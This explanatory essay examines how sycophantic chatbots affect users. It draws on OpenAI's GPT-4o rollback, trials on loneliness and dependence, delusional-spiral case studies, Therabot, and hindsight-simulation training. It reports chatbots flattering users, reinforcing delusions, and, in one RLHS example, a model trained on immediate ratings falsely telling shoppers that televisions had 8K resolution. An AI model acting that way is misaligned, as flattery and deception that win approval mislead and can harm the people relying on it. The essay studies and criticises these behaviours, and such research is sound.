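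OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch GPT‑4o's sycophancy because the test and the new reward signal both recorded whether people liked the model, and people did like it. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if user tests look good.

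OpenAI's account describes its process frankly but gives no figures on users' well-being, so it doesn't show how many people the update harmed. The company also changed several things at once, so it can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A user can rate a reply within seconds, long before its later effects appear. Suppose the man who lost his job gives five stars to reassurance that leaves him slightly worse off next month, and three stars to a question about the rent that leaves him better off. Training on those ratings makes reassurance more likely, even if nobody at the company wants that result, because the ratings don't measure how he is doing a month later.

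Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both how often chatbots approve of users' actions and some of the harm this does. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. In one test, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

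In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with invented conflicts found larger effects in the same direction. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people were less willing to make amends.

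Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions just after the conversation and did not measure whether they apologised. The "dependence" in their title is also a stated willingness to return to the chatbot. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply took the other side, so some of the difference may come from people giving way when challenged.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. They also let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not because they found its advice more useful. Offering users a choice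 of personalities is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy, and a company that trained on their choices would make its model more sycophantic.

### Conversations that fed delusions

In the most alarming reports, long conversations with a chatbot convinced people of things that were plainly untrue. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) notes that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

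The paper uses a mathematical model to argue that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly by the rules of probability. A simpler example, with invented numbers, gives the idea. A user thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he has discovered a new law of physics, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each time he asks, the chatbot offers a fact that he takes to be twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. Ten such facts double his odds ten times:

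$$\frac{1}{99}\times 2^{10}\approx 10.3$$

He is now 91 per cent sure. His arithmetic is correct, but a sycophantic chatbot would have found or invented a supporting fact whether he was right or wrong, so its facts should not have made him any surer. He can correct for this only if he knows how the chatbot selects the facts it gives him. Similarly, the man who asks whether he was to blame learns nothing from a "no" if his assistant would have given that answer whatever he had done.

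*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* reports that the logs contained 391,562 messages, that more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and that nearly half of all messages, from users and chatbots together, contained delusional ideas. Most often, the chatbot restated and extended what the user had said, and added that the user was unique or that the idea had grand implications.

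These logs show in detail how a chatbot can join in a delusion, but not how often it happens, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. Without similar logs from people who stayed well, it is also hard to tell which kinds of message contributed to the harm.

Psychiatrists at one large American medical centre identified 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 0.013 per cent of everyone who had received psychiatric care there, according to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026). Seventeen were having their first psychotic episode, and *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that such patients may be the most vulnerable. In most cases the chatbot had amplified ideas that were already distorted. In three, the psychiatrists thought it had set off symptoms in someone previously healthy.

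The true number is probably higher, since doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The three cases that chatbots apparently triggered are harder to interpret, because people can also have a first psychotic episode without using one. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin reviewed 20 media reports for *Lancet Psychiatry* and concluded that chatbots can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else.

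In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that about 0.15 per cent showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence on the AI, with some overlap between the two groups. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

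These figures show how many people a bad reply could reach. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whatever software they use, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it.

Chatbots differ a good deal in how they respond to delusions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user called Lee, who gradually came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and had him talk to five models. Qubit's *Kiderült, hogy a nagy chatbotok közül melyek hajlamosabbak pszichózisba kergetni a felhasználóit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did badly. GPT-4o agreed too readily, Grok added invented details, and Gemini tried to calm Lee but often argued as if his delusion were true. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 were more likely to question the belief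 and suggest getting help, and became safer as the conversation went on.

Newer models have since replaced all five, but the differences among those five are good evidence that developers can prevent much of this behaviour. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the replies the company wanted in 92 per cent of test conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, up from 27 per cent, and in 97 per cent of those about emotional reliance, up from 50 per cent. These are automated scores for the replies, so OpenAI would need to follow real users to find out whether those users fared any better.

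### Four weeks of daily conversation

Randomised trials can compare outcomes between groups, which case reports can't, but they will usually miss rare harms. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users would have about an 82 per cent chance of including no cases. The trials so far are informative mainly about common effects such as loneliness and attachment.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays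 could explain either change.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they were at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot made them lonelier, although news reports often treat such results as proof. Someone whose friend moved away that month, for example, might well become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

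The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, though the differences were small. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those assigned to voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Voice also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people who talked for equally long leaves out any effect voice had by prolonging conversations.

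### Did wanting and liking come apart?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, helped run a trial that directly changed the chatbot's character. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted it to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. A warm version might joke, claim to have feelings and show interest in the user's life.

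They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of these versions for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others discussed politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five differences are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
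| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Lead shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Lead grew |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | Lead shrank |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | No effect |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations | No significant effect |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged. People enjoyed the warm versions less as time went on, but became sadder about losing them and wanted more AI companionship later. A Buddhist would recognise this as a craving that had outlasted the pleasant feeling it came from. Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, not far above that of the typical model released in 2025.

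On average, the separation was modest. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access, and it is normal to be a little sad then. The researchers also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. But they sorted everyone by whether each rating rose or fell, so ordinary fluctuations would have put some people in this group anyway.

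The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11.

People who talked to an AI about their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked to it about politics. The researchers think it more likely that the emotions group missed a benefit than that the conversations directly harmed them. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group improved and the emotions group stayed about the same. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them.

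Even one conversation with a chatbot can affect what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 participants in which people discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two weeks later, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice, as did 60 per cent of those with severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The paper reports that the advice did not improve their well-being.

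### Three weeks of agreement and two weeks without AI

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in 2026. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI four times a week, and others had no AI conversations. People in the sycophantic group felt better after each conversation than those in the neutral group. But they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70, though they spent as much time with them as before. The AI had come to seem nearly as understanding as their friends and family, which appears to explain part of the drop.

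A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers listed this measure in advance as exploratory. They also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic AI did not change people's general mood compared with the other versions. Still, the man's wife can't be as available or agreeable as an assistant at eleven at night, and the assistant's log won't show whether he begins to resent her for this.

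Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the assistants' websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the two-week group could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

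Most of these people used AI for practical tasks rather than for company. Asking a brother how to fill in a form gives the two of them a reason to talk, and an assistant that fills it in removes that reason. But emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly, so the result is about loneliness more than distress as a whole.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the two-week group. If the happiest people in one group were more likely to leave, the comparison would be biased. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting for the drop-outs, but could correct only for differences they had measured. They had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, so the effect's exact size is uncertain.

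*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people who kept up a relationship with a companion chatbot tended to have lower well-being later, and that spending less time with others helped explain the link. Among continuing users, talking to the chatbot more had no separate association with later well-being. But the study didn't assign people to use chatbots, and loneliness can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it.

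### Can a chatbot treat depression?

The best results come from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average among Therabot users, anxiety by 31 per cent and eating concerns by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

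Those percentages compare users with themselves before treatment, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. The fair comparison is with the waiting list, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) confirms that Therabot did better on all three conditions. But a waiting list is easy to beat, because people on it receive no attention and know they are missing something. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but it doesn't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist or a self-help book.

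This result may be consistent with the disappointing ones. Therabot's developers trained it on established methods of psychotherapy, and its users had symptoms that treatment could reduce. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came from the general population and talked to a general-purpose model. The Dartmouth team also distinguishes Therabot from companion chatbots, which can be very engaging but nobody has trained or tested to treat illness. It warns that a chatbot can be dangerous to someone in crisis if no clinician is watching.

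*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI programme for students at several universities against a comparison group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, as one would expect when new students make friends, but it fell slightly faster among those using the programme. Their belonging and resilience also improved slightly more. The standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04. Without the comparison group, a developer could easily have credited the AI with all of the improvement.

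### Rating the advice after seeing the result

If immediate approval misleads training, one remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that requires no waiting, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the chatbot gives advice, a second model predicts what the user will do and what will result, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the advice.

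In simplified notation, an evaluator who rates advice at once is estimating the first of these quantities, and one who sees the simulated outcome is estimating the second:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how well things are expected to go for the user in that state, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The belief $b$ depends on $z$, so a chatbot can raise the first quantity just by making the user more hopeful. The second uses $P^W$, the beliefs of the simulating model. If that model never sees the conversation, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

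Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight told the truth. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service, learned whether their purchase met their needs, and rated the service again.

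| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that looked only at them could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. The improvement carried over to other tests, but only slightly to sycophancy. On one benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667.

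Hindsight simulation depends on the simulating model predicting consequences accurately. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the model's errors, because they don't depend on what it tells the user. That is a good defence against deception, but the model's errors can still train the chatbot to give less helpful responses. Suppose that 40 per cent of men sleep well a month after nightly reassurance, and 60 per cent after help with the rent. If the model predicts 70 per cent for reassurance, evaluators will prefer it, and more training will make the chatbot choose it more consistently.

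The defence is also weaker for distress than for shopping. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about it, so the simulator can leave out the conversation. But for the man who lost his job, the conversation is the treatment, so the simulator has to include it to predict its effect. What the chatbot says could skew that prediction, and training would then favour replies for which the predictions were too optimistic. These might well be the most comforting replies, because people often write about a comforting conversation but seldom about the month after it.

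Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with long-term effects will need more than a simple simulation. A sensible next step would be to check the simulator's predictions against what happened to real people and use it only where they were accurate.

### How can an assistant learn from real outcomes?

The most direct way is to follow up, as the good physician in the Buddhist discourse does. An assistant could check on the man again after a month. The timing affects what it would find. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had gone without AI felt more competent and independent two weeks after the trial ended, though not on its last day. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, however. An assistant should not assume that a man who stops replying has recovered, because he may have found a job or he may be too depressed to write.

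Follow-up alone can't show what caused a change, so companies also need randomised trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual threshold, a simple trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, which is a lot for a university study but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Companies already compare versions of their chatbots on users. To run such a trial, they would need to ask people's permission, measure how their lives are going some weeks later as well as their reactions, and publish the results. A trial should compare only replies that clinicians consider reasonable, leave out people in crisis, and stop early if one group is doing badly. Even trials of this size could easily miss rare harms, so those need a separate system for collecting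 reports.

With the man's agreement, the assistant could run a small trial on him alone. Each week, a coin toss could decide whether it answers his question or helps him put it off until morning. Whole weeks are better than single nights, because an answer tonight may affect how much he wants one tomorrow. A few weeks of this would give evidence specific to him, though it would be weak.

The assistant should also ask him what he thinks. His answer before it helps can change which help it gives, and his answer afterwards can reveal effects it didn't expect. It should ask about his life, with questions he can answer accurately, such as "Have you talked to your wife about this since last week?" Asking "Did you find this conversation helpful?" invites another thumbs-up. He still can't know how he would have done without the assistant, just as the men who remembered their Cambridge-Somerville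 counsellors fondly couldn't know how they would have done without counselling.

When an assistant isn't sure what will help, it should prefer small, reversible steps, such as suggesting that the man wait ten minutes before asking again. If it advises him to leave his wife or skip an interview, he may not get another chance. Companies should also prefer changes they can reverse. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't undo whatever users had already done on the sycophantic version's advice. Releasing an update to a few consenting users first, and waiting long enough to see later effects, would limit that damage.

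Some people in distress need someone who can see them, notice that they have lost weight and call if they miss an appointment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes training the model to guide people towards friends, family or professional care, and adding access to crisis hotlines. This matters most in long conversations, where OpenAI's safeguards needed strengthening, as the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*.

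A referral doesn't help if nobody is free to see him. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that some users have told Anthropic's model Claude they came to it because they couldn't afford professional help. So the assistant should ask whether he got an appointment and when it is. If the appointment is three months away, the assistant can help him look for a cheaper or quicker service, encourage him to tell his brother what is going on, and keep checking how he is until someone sees him.
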